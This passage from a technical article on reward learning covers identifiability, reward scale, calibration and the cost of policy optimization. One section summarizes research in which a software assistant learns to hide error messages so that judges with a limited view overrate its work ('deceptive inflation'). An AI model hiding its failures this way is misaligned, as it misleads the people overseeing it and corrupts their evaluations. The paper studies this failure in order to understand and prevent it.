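| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of full trajectories, plus scaling and possibly more | Not always |

Ideal noisy comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity than ideal demonstrations, although a single demonstration usually carries more information than a single comparison. Even unlimited demonstrations show only how often a person takes each action in each state. Potential shaping lowers Q(s, a) by the same Φ(s) for every action in a state, and redistribution does not change Q, so neither affects these frequencies. But both can affect a judge's answers about fragments. With β = 1, a judge who compares a step onto the rug cell with a step onto bare floor picks the rug with probability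 0.12 under the owner's reward and 0.95 under the shaped one.

The extra information is useful if the environment changes. In the earlier gamble, which pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, demonstrations determine only the average of 0.4. A reward of 0.4 for both winning and losing fits them just as well. This is harmless while the odds stay the same. If the chance of winning rises to 0.5, the true average is 2, so the gamble beats a certain return of 1, but the flat reward still gives 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ at all in the new environment, then for any average you choose, some reward fits the demonstrations and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the outcome of a step. They suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

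The result for comparisons depends on inverting the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)}$$

To recover the sizes of reward differences from comparisons, the learner must know β, because it cannot otherwise separate β from the scale of the reward. It must also know the probability of each answer, which requires showing judges every pair many times. The noise must also be exactly logistic. Suppose judges answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the model with β = 1. A learner that ignores the random answers infers a reward difference of 2.28 when the true difference is 3, and 2.90 when it is 6. It gets the order right, but it infers that the second difference is only 27% larger than the first, when it is twice as large.

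Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. These comparisons determine the reward for each step exactly, but a judge can hardly say whether a one-second clip is better than no clip.

### Order without size

A learner can infer only the order of the returns from noiseless answers. Knox and colleagues show that this order may not determine the best policy. In their example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action is equally likely to lose 10 or win some amount w. For any positive w, a noiseless judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. But the risky action is better on average if w is 11 and worse if w is 9.

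Noisy answers would distinguish these cases in principle. But with β = 1, the judge would prefer safety to winning only about once in 60,000 comparisons if w is 11, and about once in 8,100 if w is 9, so a learner would need tens of thousands of answers about this one pair. It would need far fewer if it could also show clips with returns in between and add up the smaller differences. Another remedy is to ask judges about lotteries, such as whether they prefer an even chance of winning or losing to certain safety. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences between all such lotteries determine the returns up to scale and an additive constant.

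Even when outcomes are certain, the ranking of clips may not determine which behavior is best if all clips have the same length. Suppose a robot can leave a building in one step with reward −10 or in two steps with reward −4 each. The two-step exit has the higher total reward, but if its steps had reward −6 each, the one-step exit would. Single-step clips are ranked the same way in both cases, with the −10 step below the other two, which are tied. Knox and colleagues construct similar examples for any fixed clip length.

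### Constants that cancel

Even noisy comparisons cannot determine a constant that cancels from every comparison. If both clips in each pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both returns equally. This is harmless if all complete trajectories also have the same length, but otherwise it can change the best policy. For example, suppose a robot earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step gives it +1 per step, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. Another solution is to include clips in which the robot reaches the goal before the clip ends. The remaining steps earn nothing, so the constant no longer cancels.

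Comparisons of one-step clips also cannot determine the discount factor, which can affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the discount factor.

When judges compare responses from language models, they usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The learner can therefore add a constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt without changing any predicted judgment, and the constant can be different for each prompt. If a reward model gives a poem a score of 3 and an answer about tax a score of 1, this doesn't mean that the poem is the better response. The relative level of the two prompts' rewards comes from the network's architecture and training, not from the judges' comparisons.

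These constants do not affect a policy that only chooses between responses to the same prompt. They matter if an engineer applies one score threshold to all prompts, or uses average scores to decide which topics a model handles badly. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would determine the differences between the constants, but a judge may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

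The same happens in other tasks if the two trajectories in a pair always start in the same state. Potential shaping can then use a different Φ at each starting state, as it can with demonstrations. For language models, comparing only responses to the same prompt therefore has no advantage over demonstrations. A softmax demonstrator gives a response the log-probability βR − log Z, where Z depends only on the prompt. Unlimited demonstrations therefore determine each response's return up to a constant for each prompt, which is all that unlimited comparisons within prompts determine.

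### Pairs that nobody compared

The 4,096 sequences of six moves in the rug room form about 8.4 million pairs, but a learner does not need all of them. Suppose each trajectory's return is unrelated to the others. The comparisons form a graph with a dot for each trajectory and a line for each compared pair. If the lines connect all the dots, the learner can find the difference between any two returns by adding the differences along a path. This takes as few as 4,095 pairs. Longer paths are less accurate because the errors add up. If the pairs along a path are equally informative, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

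If the graph of comparisons has separate parts, adding a constant to all returns in one part doesn't change any predicted preference. For example, adding a constant to the returns of all responses to one prompt has no effect on the predictions, because no comparison connects responses to different prompts.

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons also provide information about trajectories that nobody compared, but they may not determine every weight. In the rug room, a detour takes two more moves than the straight route and avoids two rug cells. Comparing these routes determines only the weight per move minus the weight per rug cell, which is 1. The owner's weights of −1 per move and −2 per rug cell fit, but so do weights of 3 and 2, which would reward the robot for walking on the rug. Repeating the comparison can't distinguish between these weights. The learner needs a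 pair whose features differ in another way, such as a detour and another six-move route that enters one rug cell. To learn the value of the goal, it also needs a comparison that includes a trip that doesn't end there.

Zhu and colleagues give an error bound that covers both cases. Let xᵢ be the difference between the feature totals of the two trajectories in pair i, and let Σ be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all n pairs. If e is the error in the d fitted weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

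$$e^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)\,e \;\le\; C^2\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n} + \lambda B^2\right)$$

where C is a constant, B is the assumed maximum length of the weight vector, and λ is any positive number.

The term eᵀΣe is the average squared error in the predicted return differences over the compared pairs, so the bound guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the data. If changing the weights in some direction leaves the predicted return differences for all the compared pairs unchanged, Σ is zero in that direction. Only the λ term then remains on the left-hand side, and it gives a limit on the error in that direction that is no better than proportional to B, however much data there is. If there is no such direction, λ can be zero, and the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

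The number κ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward that the assumptions allow. If that reward is 10, κ is about 0.000045, and dividing by κ² multiplies the error term by almost 500 million. This is a worst case, but it reflects the difficulty of distinguishing a reward difference of 9 from one of 11. When a judge is almost certain to prefer one side, the answers give little information about the size of the difference.

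If each trajectory has its own return, its feature vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Σ is then the Laplacian matrix, divided by n, of the graph that links compared trajectories, and eᵀΣe is the average of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² over the compared pairs. This average is zero exactly when all errors within each connected part of the graph are equal. If the whole graph is connected, the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant added to all of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an experimenter who can choose the next pair should pick the one whose feature difference the existing pairs cover worst.

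In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that the framework of Skalse and colleagues shows only whether ambiguity about the reward could cause a loss, not how large the loss could be. They also criticise the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit.

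Suppose the learner in the rug room has compared only the straight route with the detour, and the weight per rug cell is known to lie between −2 and 2. The detour is better than the straight route under every reward that fits this comparison, so choosing between those two carries no risk. If the robot must choose between the detour and the six-move route that enters one rug cell, either choice could lose 2. Tossing a coin limits the worst-case average loss to 1, and only more data can reduce it further.

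### How much one answer reveals

Even if the comparisons leave no gaps, each answer carries at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible answers. Noise reduces this. If an observer thinks the rug owner is equally likely to dislike the rug or not mind it, and β is 1, one choice between the detour and the straight route carries about 0.47 bits. A demonstration of six moves can carry up to 12 bits, since there are 4,096 possible sequences, but most carry much less.

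Brown and colleagues tested how many trajectories their pairwise method and the standard Bayesian method for demonstrations each need. They used 100 random six-by-six grids, which are small enough for the standard method to be feasible, and each reward was a weighted sum of four features. In one experiment, both methods received optimal demonstrations. These came without rankings, so Brown and colleagues created comparisons for the pairwise method by labelling each demonstration as better than random trajectories. In another experiment, both methods received random trajectories, ranked by the true reward. The table gives the average shortfall of the resulting policy from the best possible return.

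| Trajectories | Optimal, demonstration likelihood | Optimal, manufactured comparisons | Random, demonstration likelihood | Random and ranked, pairwise likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 3.512 | 1.796 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 3.319 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 2.791 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 3.078 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 3.158 | 0.006 |

With optimal demonstrations, the demonstration likelihood was slightly better for up to five trajectories and clearly better beyond that. The manufactured comparisons stopped helping after about twenty, probably because they show only that optimal behaviour beats random behaviour, not which of two reasonable paths is better.

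The demonstration likelihood failed on random trajectories because it treated them as nearly optimal. A version that could learn from both good and bad examples did better, but with twenty ranked trajectories its shortfall was still at least 0.843, compared with 0.006 for the pairwise method on the same twenty.

Ten ranked random trajectories thus worked about as well as ten optimal demonstrations, but ranking them takes more judgments. Ranking ten trajectories orders 45 pairs and gives up to 21.8 bits of information. Ranking two orders only one pair, which explains the large shortfall in the first row. The rankings contained no mistakes, so human judges would probably need more trajectories.

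### Judges who follow a different rule

So far, the learner's model of the person has been correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is never realistic for demonstrations, because the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model. Comparisons also require a model of the judge, and the usual one is wrong if, as Knox and colleagues propose, judges compare trajectories by regret instead of return.

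When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T is

$$V^*(s_0) - \big(R(\text{clip}) + V^*(s_T)\big)$$

where V* is the best return still achievable from a state. If every step costs 1, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a return of −2. The return model predicts that a judge is indifferent. But the clip towards the goal has zero regret and the other has positive regret, so the regret model predicts that a judge prefers the first.

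If judges follow regret and the learner knows it, unlimited comparisons always determine the set of best policies, even without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. This is because clips of optimal behaviour have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the top-ranked clips contain all the optimal actions and no others. However, the learner needs V* to calculate regret, so it must solve the planning problem for each candidate reward. This brings back the computation that the pairwise likelihood had removed. Knox and colleagues reduce it by calculating in advance the average feature totals of a fixed set of policies, then using the best of these policies under each candidate reward to approximate V*.

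They tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a participant gave. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

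With training sets of about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the return model did, but with 181 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs only to help the return model, and without those pairs it led to a policy that did worse than acting at random.

A learner that mistakes regret for return may still find the right policy. When outcomes are certain, the fitted reward for a step is its negative regret, r + V*(s′) − V*(s). This is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, so it has the same best policies. But the learner must be able to represent this more complicated reward, and an error in the constant per step can still reverse the goal of the task. The fitted reward also includes V*, so it may be wrong in a new environment.

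Judges may also see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such a judge forms a belief about the hidden part and compares average returns under that belief. In their example, a software assistant can hide error messages, and half of its attempts to install a program fail. A success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. After a hidden failure, the judge sees an empty log and is 90% sure that the assistant did not try, so the judge values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. A learner that ignores the judge's limited view gives attempts with hidden errors an average return of (5 − 0.6)/2 = 2.2, and attempts with visible errors (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5. The assistant learns to hide its errors, although the true average return for doing so is (5 − 6)/2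 = −0.5.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes the judge overestimate its return. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy accepts a lower true return to keep the judge from underestimating that return. For example, an assistant with a sceptical judge might fill the log with details that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always looks the same to the judge, any policy that maximises the judge's estimate of return but not the true return must show at least one of these failures.

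Modelling the judge's belief helps but may not remove the ambiguity. Even if the learner knows the belief exactly, the answers determine only the average return under each belief, up to a constant. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases. A reward that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors still fits if it undervalues success with visible errors enough to keep the average the same. Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way when an action has several possible outcomes. In the example with the sceptical judge, however, the answers determine the returns up to a constant.

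Lang and colleagues tested both approaches with simulated judges in four versions of these examples. Modelling the judge's limited view led to the best policy in three versions, while ignoring it never did. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because rewards that make other policies best also fit the data. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the fitted returns. But the beliefs are hard to specify, since people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what judges expect about the features that affect the reward.

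## Can the fitted probabilities and reward magnitudes be trusted?

People use the numbers from a fitted reward in three ways. They may convert the difference between two returns into a preference probability. These probabilities are calibrated if judges prefer the favoured trajectory in 70% of the pairs where the model predicts 70%, and likewise for every other value. They may treat the size of a difference as a measure of importance, so that a gap of 2 matters twice as much as a gap of 1. Or they may compare a single score with zero, for example by treating every positive score as acceptable.

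Comparisons test only the probabilities. Doubling all returns and halving β leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and so does adding 100 to all returns. The returns of even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore have an arbitrary scale and zero.

### Reward in units of the judge's noise

Engineers usually set β to 1. A fitted gap of 1 then means the judge picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, whatever the judge's true gap is. Suppose two rug owners have the same tastes, and both value the detour's return 2 higher. A careful owner with β = 3 picks the detour 99.8% of the time, and a hurried owner with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 6 for the careful owner and 1 for the hurried one.

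Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the problem with Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine unknown parameters. If the true gap is Δ and the judge picks the better trajectory with probability q, one answer carries this information about Δ and β:

$$I = q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank one, so the data give no information about one direction of change in β and Δ. Raising β slightly and lowering Δ by the same percentage leaves q unchanged. Every further answer about the pair adds another copy of this matrix, so repeated answers make the estimate of the product βΔ more precise but never determine β and Δ separately.

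A learner also needs more answers when the product βΔ is small. By Xing's lower bound, it needs at least 3.24/(βΔ)² answers to identify the better of two trajectories with at most a 5% chance of error. If βΔ is 0.1, that is at least 324 answers, whether the product is small because the trajectories are nearly equal or because the judge is barely paying attention.

### Four wins out of four

The data may not even determine the product. If A beats B in three of four comparisons, the likelihood is p³(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins, and it is highest at p = 3/4. The estimated gap is then ln 3, about 1.10. Its standard error is about 1.15, so four comparisons are too few to estimate the gap precisely. If A wins all four, the likelihood is p⁴, which keeps rising as the gap grows, so the estimate is infinite.

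Statisticians call data separable if some reward ranks every answer correctly. Scaling up such a reward always improves the fit, so the data alone cannot limit its size. One option is to add a penalty of (λ/2)g² to the loss, where g is the fitted gap. The table shows the result for four wins out of four.

| Penalty strength λ | Fitted gap | Predicted probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 74% |
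| 0.1 | 2.65 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 4.48 | 99% |

The same answers support a reward gap of 1 or 4, depending on a setting the engineer chose. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Large preference data sets often have a single answer per pair, and a flexible neural network can come close to separating the preferred options from the rejected ones.

Some methods make the choice of reward scale explicit. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) fits noiseless preferences with a linear program. The program finds weights under which the preferred trajectory scores higher by at least a tolerance ε, with the absolute values of the weights summing to at most B. Multiplying both ε and B by ten multiplies every solution by ten, so these two settings determine the scale.

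### Longer clips, surer predictions

Because a return is a sum over steps, the Bradley-Terry model's predicted confidence grows with the length of the clips. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.1 more reward at every step. With β = 1, the model predicts that judges prefer it 62% of the time if the clips have 5 steps and 99.3% of the time if they have 50. But judges who go by a general impression of quality may be about equally confident in both cases, and a reward fitted to short clips will then be badly overconfident about long ones.

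*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) divides each return by the trajectory's length, because its demonstrations vary in length. With this change, the prediction in the example is 52% for both clips. But averaging can remove the penalty for taking longer. If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it finishes, a trip of 4 steps and a trip of 40 both average −1, and the model predicts no preference between them. Reward models for language mostly avoid the problem, since they give the whole response one score instead of adding up scores for its parts.

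### What the missing Z would have supplied

Z would have turned a single trajectory's return into a probability relative to all alternatives. Hoegerman and Losey write that Z "serves to calibrate our human model". The result is the probability that this person would produce the trajectory, not the probability that the trajectory is good.

Demonstrations also determine only the product βR, because doubling R and halving β changes neither exp(βR) nor Z. In Hoegerman and Losey's method, the designer sets β, and a sensible value depends on the task. Their simulated people acted almost at random below β = 5 and always chose the best trajectory above β = 25, while other authors routinely use β = 1.

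A bad approximation of Z also makes the learner's probabilities miscalibrated. As β grows, the robot that ignored Z in the cup example becomes certain that the cup should be vertical, whatever the person demonstrates. So a learner that uses comparisons gives up a probability that a demonstration learner gets only if it knows the choice set and computes Z well.

### Measured calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability, and computes

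$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|f_m - p_m\right|$$

where bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, p_m is their average predicted probability, and f_m is how often the predicted event happened. An error of 0.1 means that predictions are off by ten percentage points on average.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback data set and tested them on the standard RewardBench benchmark. For base models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 with each of four methods for estimating uncertainty. The researchers had first discarded training settings with an error above 0.05 on validation data, so these results are for models selected for good calibration. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

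The order of the items matters in such tests. *RewardUQ* counts every comparison twice, once in each order. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests rewards for control tasks, always puts the preferred trajectory second, so its calibration plots cover only half the range of probabilities.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) evaluated reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses, and used the Plackett-Luce formula to turn the four scores into probabilities. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, perhaps because a small slip makes such an answer completely wrong. The benchmark's answer key treats one response as right, so a model that correctly predicts a 70–30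 split among human judges would look underconfident if the response that 70% prefer is always the one marked right.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses human votes instead. Eight language models score pairs of responses, and the paper fits one β per judge to convert that judge's score differences into probabilities of agreeing with the human choice. This single parameter was enough to make the scores fairly well calibrated for seven of the eight judges, with errors between 0.027 and 0.058.

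A model can be well calibrated on pairs but poorly calibrated on whole rankings. In an example by Thies and colleagues, all six rankings of three items are equally likely, but a model gives two opposite rankings a probability of 1/3 each and the other four 1/12 each. The model correctly predicts 50% for every pair, although its probability for each ranking is wrong. Thies and colleagues also fitted ranking models to data sets on films and politics. Separate classifiers for each pair gave the best-calibrated pairwise predictions. Converting these predictions into Plackett-Luce strengths, which forces them to fit one score per item, made them poorly calibrated.

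### When attention varies

A single β can correct the scale only if all judges and pairs have the same β. Xing's model lets it vary from pair to pair and adds a default η, which stands for influences such as the order of the options or a familiar format:

$$\log\frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)} = \eta + \beta\,\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big)$$

The idea comes from the economics of rational inattention, in which information takes effort to acquire and people acquire only as much as seems worthwhile. β is high when a difference is easy to notice and low when noticing it takes effort. An even split of votes can therefore mean that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that few judges find, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

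Varying attention can even reverse the fitted order. Suppose A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0. Judges pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they pick B over C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting returns are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that A beats B only 47% of the time. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would produce the same fit.

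To check for such distortions in real data, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning no single score per model can represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The best-fitting scores still lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so the misfit was small. It may come from pooling different prompts and voters instead of from attention.

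Differences between judges can be much larger. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, so a gap of 1 led to the right answer 61% of the time for one person and 94% for another. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds for equal bars and 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single answer. However, judging bars is a perceptual task, and nobody knows whether response times are as useful when people judge essays.

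*Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of judges its own temperature (1/β). This can stop one group's noise from distorting predictions for another, but the method also lets the reward depend on the group, so doubling both a group's rewards and its temperature leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale of each group's rewards therefore remains arbitrary. Separate temperatures also don't account for attention that varies between pairs.

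### Asking how much better

A binary answer doesn't record how strongly the judge prefers the winner. Papadimitriou and Brown show the effect in a simulation where a robot should avoid an orange region (penalty 10) and a red region (penalty 100). They sorted 180 demonstrations into equal groups of good, bad and very bad. Their model, fitted only to the order of the groups, identified both regions as forbidden but underestimated how much worse the red one was.

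They then added a margin m to the comparison. With average rewards R̄ per step and β = 1, the probability in the loss becomes

$$\sigma(\bar R_1 - \bar R_2 - m)$$

so the winner needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. A simulated expert stated that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. Papadimitriou and Brown tried different margins until the fitted rewards roughly matched this ratio, and the estimated penalties became much more accurate. The improvement came from the expert's statement about the ratio, which the binary comparisons did not contain.

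The drawback of the margin is that the formula no longer gives valid choice probabilities. With a margin of 2.9 and two equally good trajectories, each wins with probability 0.05, so the two probabilities add up to 0.10 instead of 1. A user who wants preference probabilities has to recalibrate the fitted reward.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead has a language model assign a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher, if both ratings are drawn independently:

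$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(s_1 = i)\,P(s_2 < i)$$

A wide spread of ratings shows uncertainty in the model's prediction, and two peaks can represent disagreement among judges. But comparisons do not determine the distances between ratings, because renaming the top rating from 9 to 100 would not change any prediction. The method therefore labels some responses as bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9) to give the scale fixed points. In a test on 200 responses chosen by experts, these labels moved the scores for good and bad responses into the matching ranges.

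On RewardBench, the calibration error was 26.7% for the baseline, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% for the ordinal model with added labels. The baseline appears to be the underlying language model without reward training, so these figures are not evidence of an advantage over a Bradley-Terry model. In a separate role-playing test, with training on a mixture of data, a Bradley-Terry model ranked 73.8% of pairs correctly, a Bradley-Terry model with margins 75.3%, the ordinal model 74.4% and the ordinal model with labels 75.8%. For both kinds of model, adding information about quality improved accuracy more than switching from one score to nine ratings did.

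### Which remedies work?

Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one number T, fitted on held-out comparisons. If a model predicts 90% for pairs that judges split 70–30, T = 2.6 brings the prediction down to 70%. The method takes little compute and never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot repair the reversed ranking of A and B above. Because T is the same for every pair, it also cannot correct overconfidence about long clips and underconfidence about short ones at the same time. The corrected score differences are still in units of the judge's noise.

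Calibration also depends on the held-out labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes a single correct label, and tests it on images each labelled by about 51 people. If 60% of judges prefer one response and the labels record only the majority's choice, the fit will push the prediction towards 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead fits T to the full distribution of labels, which makes 60% the target.

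Repeated labels supply this distribution, but they are not required. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to state probabilities, using either the average of several labels or one label per pair. With single labels, it scores the judge by a rule whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. One randomly chosen vote per pair is therefore a sound but noisy target, while a majority vote hides how divided the votes were.

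Ties are evidence that a gap is small, but their effect on the scale depends on how the learner counts them. Suppose A wins 60 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 20. Dropping the ties gives a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, while counting each tie as half a win for each side gives ln(70/30), or 0.85. *From Uncertain Judgments* drops human ties when it fits β, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' linear program requires tied trajectories to have exactly equal returns. In Xing's Arena data, where 31% of votes were ties, counting them as half wins weakened the evidence for cycles to p = 0.06.

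Ratings can supply both a scale and a zero if raters use the numbers consistently. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that accurate individual scores also give accurate pairwise predictions. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, and the gap between two scores contains the errors of both, so the average error in a predicted probability is at most half the typical (root-mean-square) error in a score. This requires scores on the scale that governs the judges' choices, and a five-point rating may not be on that scale. Accurate pairwise predictions do not guarantee accurate scores, since the predictions can be perfect even when every score is too high by 100.

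A fixed reference item gives the reward scale a meaningful zero without ratings. If judges compare every response to a prompt with the same reference answer, and the learner sets that answer's reward to zero, a positive score means that the response usually beats the reference. Scores are comparable across prompts only if the references are equally good, because comparisons within prompts leave an undetermined additive constant for each prompt. A reference that nearly always loses is of little use, because the wins then form separable data.

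*RewardUQ* instead centres scores by penalizing the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This keeps the scores of different reward models from differing by arbitrary constants, which would exaggerate the models' disagreement. But the penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so zero does not mark a boundary between good and bad responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before using reward scores to block unsafe answers or route questions between models. This step needs examples labelled as safe or unsafe, because comparisons alone do not determine the boundary between them.

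### Where scale matters

The scale of fitted rewards matters when an engineer adds them together. Suppose a response is better than another by 1 in helpfulness and worse by 1.5 in safety, so it should lose overall. If the helpfulness judges have β = 2 and the safety judges have β = 1, the fitted gaps are +2 and −1.5, and the response wins. The sum gives more weight to the criterion whose judges are more consistent, even if that criterion isn't more important.

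The same problem arises when a policy's objective combines reward with a penalty, such as one for energy use or for deviating from a reference policy. If weaker regularization doubles the fitted rewards, a fixed penalty has half as much influence.

Decisions that take account of risk also depend on the scale of the returns. Suppose an agent maximizes the average return minus 0.2 times the variance, and it can choose between a certain return of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4. The gamble scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the agent takes it. Doubling all returns changes the scores to 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 for the gamble and 2 for the certain option, so the agent takes the certain option instead.

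An agent that maximizes only the average return would choose the gamble at either scale. When outcomes are random, it needs the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, but not their unit. Order alone is enough to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, or the best complete trajectory when outcomes are certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also evaluate their rewards by order, checking how closely the learned and true rewards agree in ranking 500 trajectories from the same starting state.

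## Why does policy optimization stay expensive when reward fitting is cheap?

A fitted reward can score any trajectory, but it doesn't generate trajectories. An engineer who wants a robot to cross the room, or a language model to answer a question, still needs a policy. Finding a good one is the same planning problem that made Z hard to compute, since log Z is a soft value. Learning from comparisons avoids this problem during reward fitting, so the learner solves it less often, but usually still at least once.

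### Counting policy optimizations

When a learner fits a reward to demonstrations, it alternates between optimizing a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward. With a fixed set of comparisons, it repeats only the adjustment and optimizes a policy once at the end. T-REX, introduced by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, does this with ranked demonstrations. It fits the reward by solving a classification problem, which needs no access to the environment, and then solves a single reinforcement learning problem.

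Let F be the time one reward update takes, P the time one policy optimization from scratch takes, U the number of reward updates, and M the number of rounds. The last column of the table uses invented values: F is one second, P is ten hours, U is 10,000 and M is five.

| Evidence | Policy optimizations | Total cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | One per reward update | U(F + P) | 11 years |
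| Fixed set of comparisons | One, after fitting | UF + P | 13 hours |
| Comparisons gathered in M rounds | One per round | UF + MP | 53 hours |

In practice, the gap is smaller. A learner can start each policy optimization from the previous policy, and guided cost learning takes only one step of policy optimization per round.

The last row describes learners that collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once: the policy acted in the environment and trained on the predicted rewards, judges compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward network trained on all the answers so far. This is one long policy optimization under a changing reward, which limits the choice of algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, because these had coped with changing rewards before. For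 the simulated robots, they also had to tune the bonus for random behaviour, since their algorithm could otherwise explore too little after the reward changed.

If each policy takes days to train, an engineer will prefer a few rounds with many comparisons each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this may require more labels in total, because many of them concern behaviour that a newer policy would no longer show.

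### Five minutes and ten hours

In the fast Bayesian method of Brown and colleagues, called Bayesian REX, the learner receives 12 ranked demonstrations of an Atari game, which form 66 pairs. If every weight of the reward network could vary, each candidate would need a new pass through the network for every step of every demonstration. Freezing all but the last layer allows the learner to make these passes once and store the feature totals. For m demonstrations of T steps, N samples and k features, the cost falls from

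$$O(mTN|R|) \quad \text{to} \quad O(mT|R| + mkN)$$

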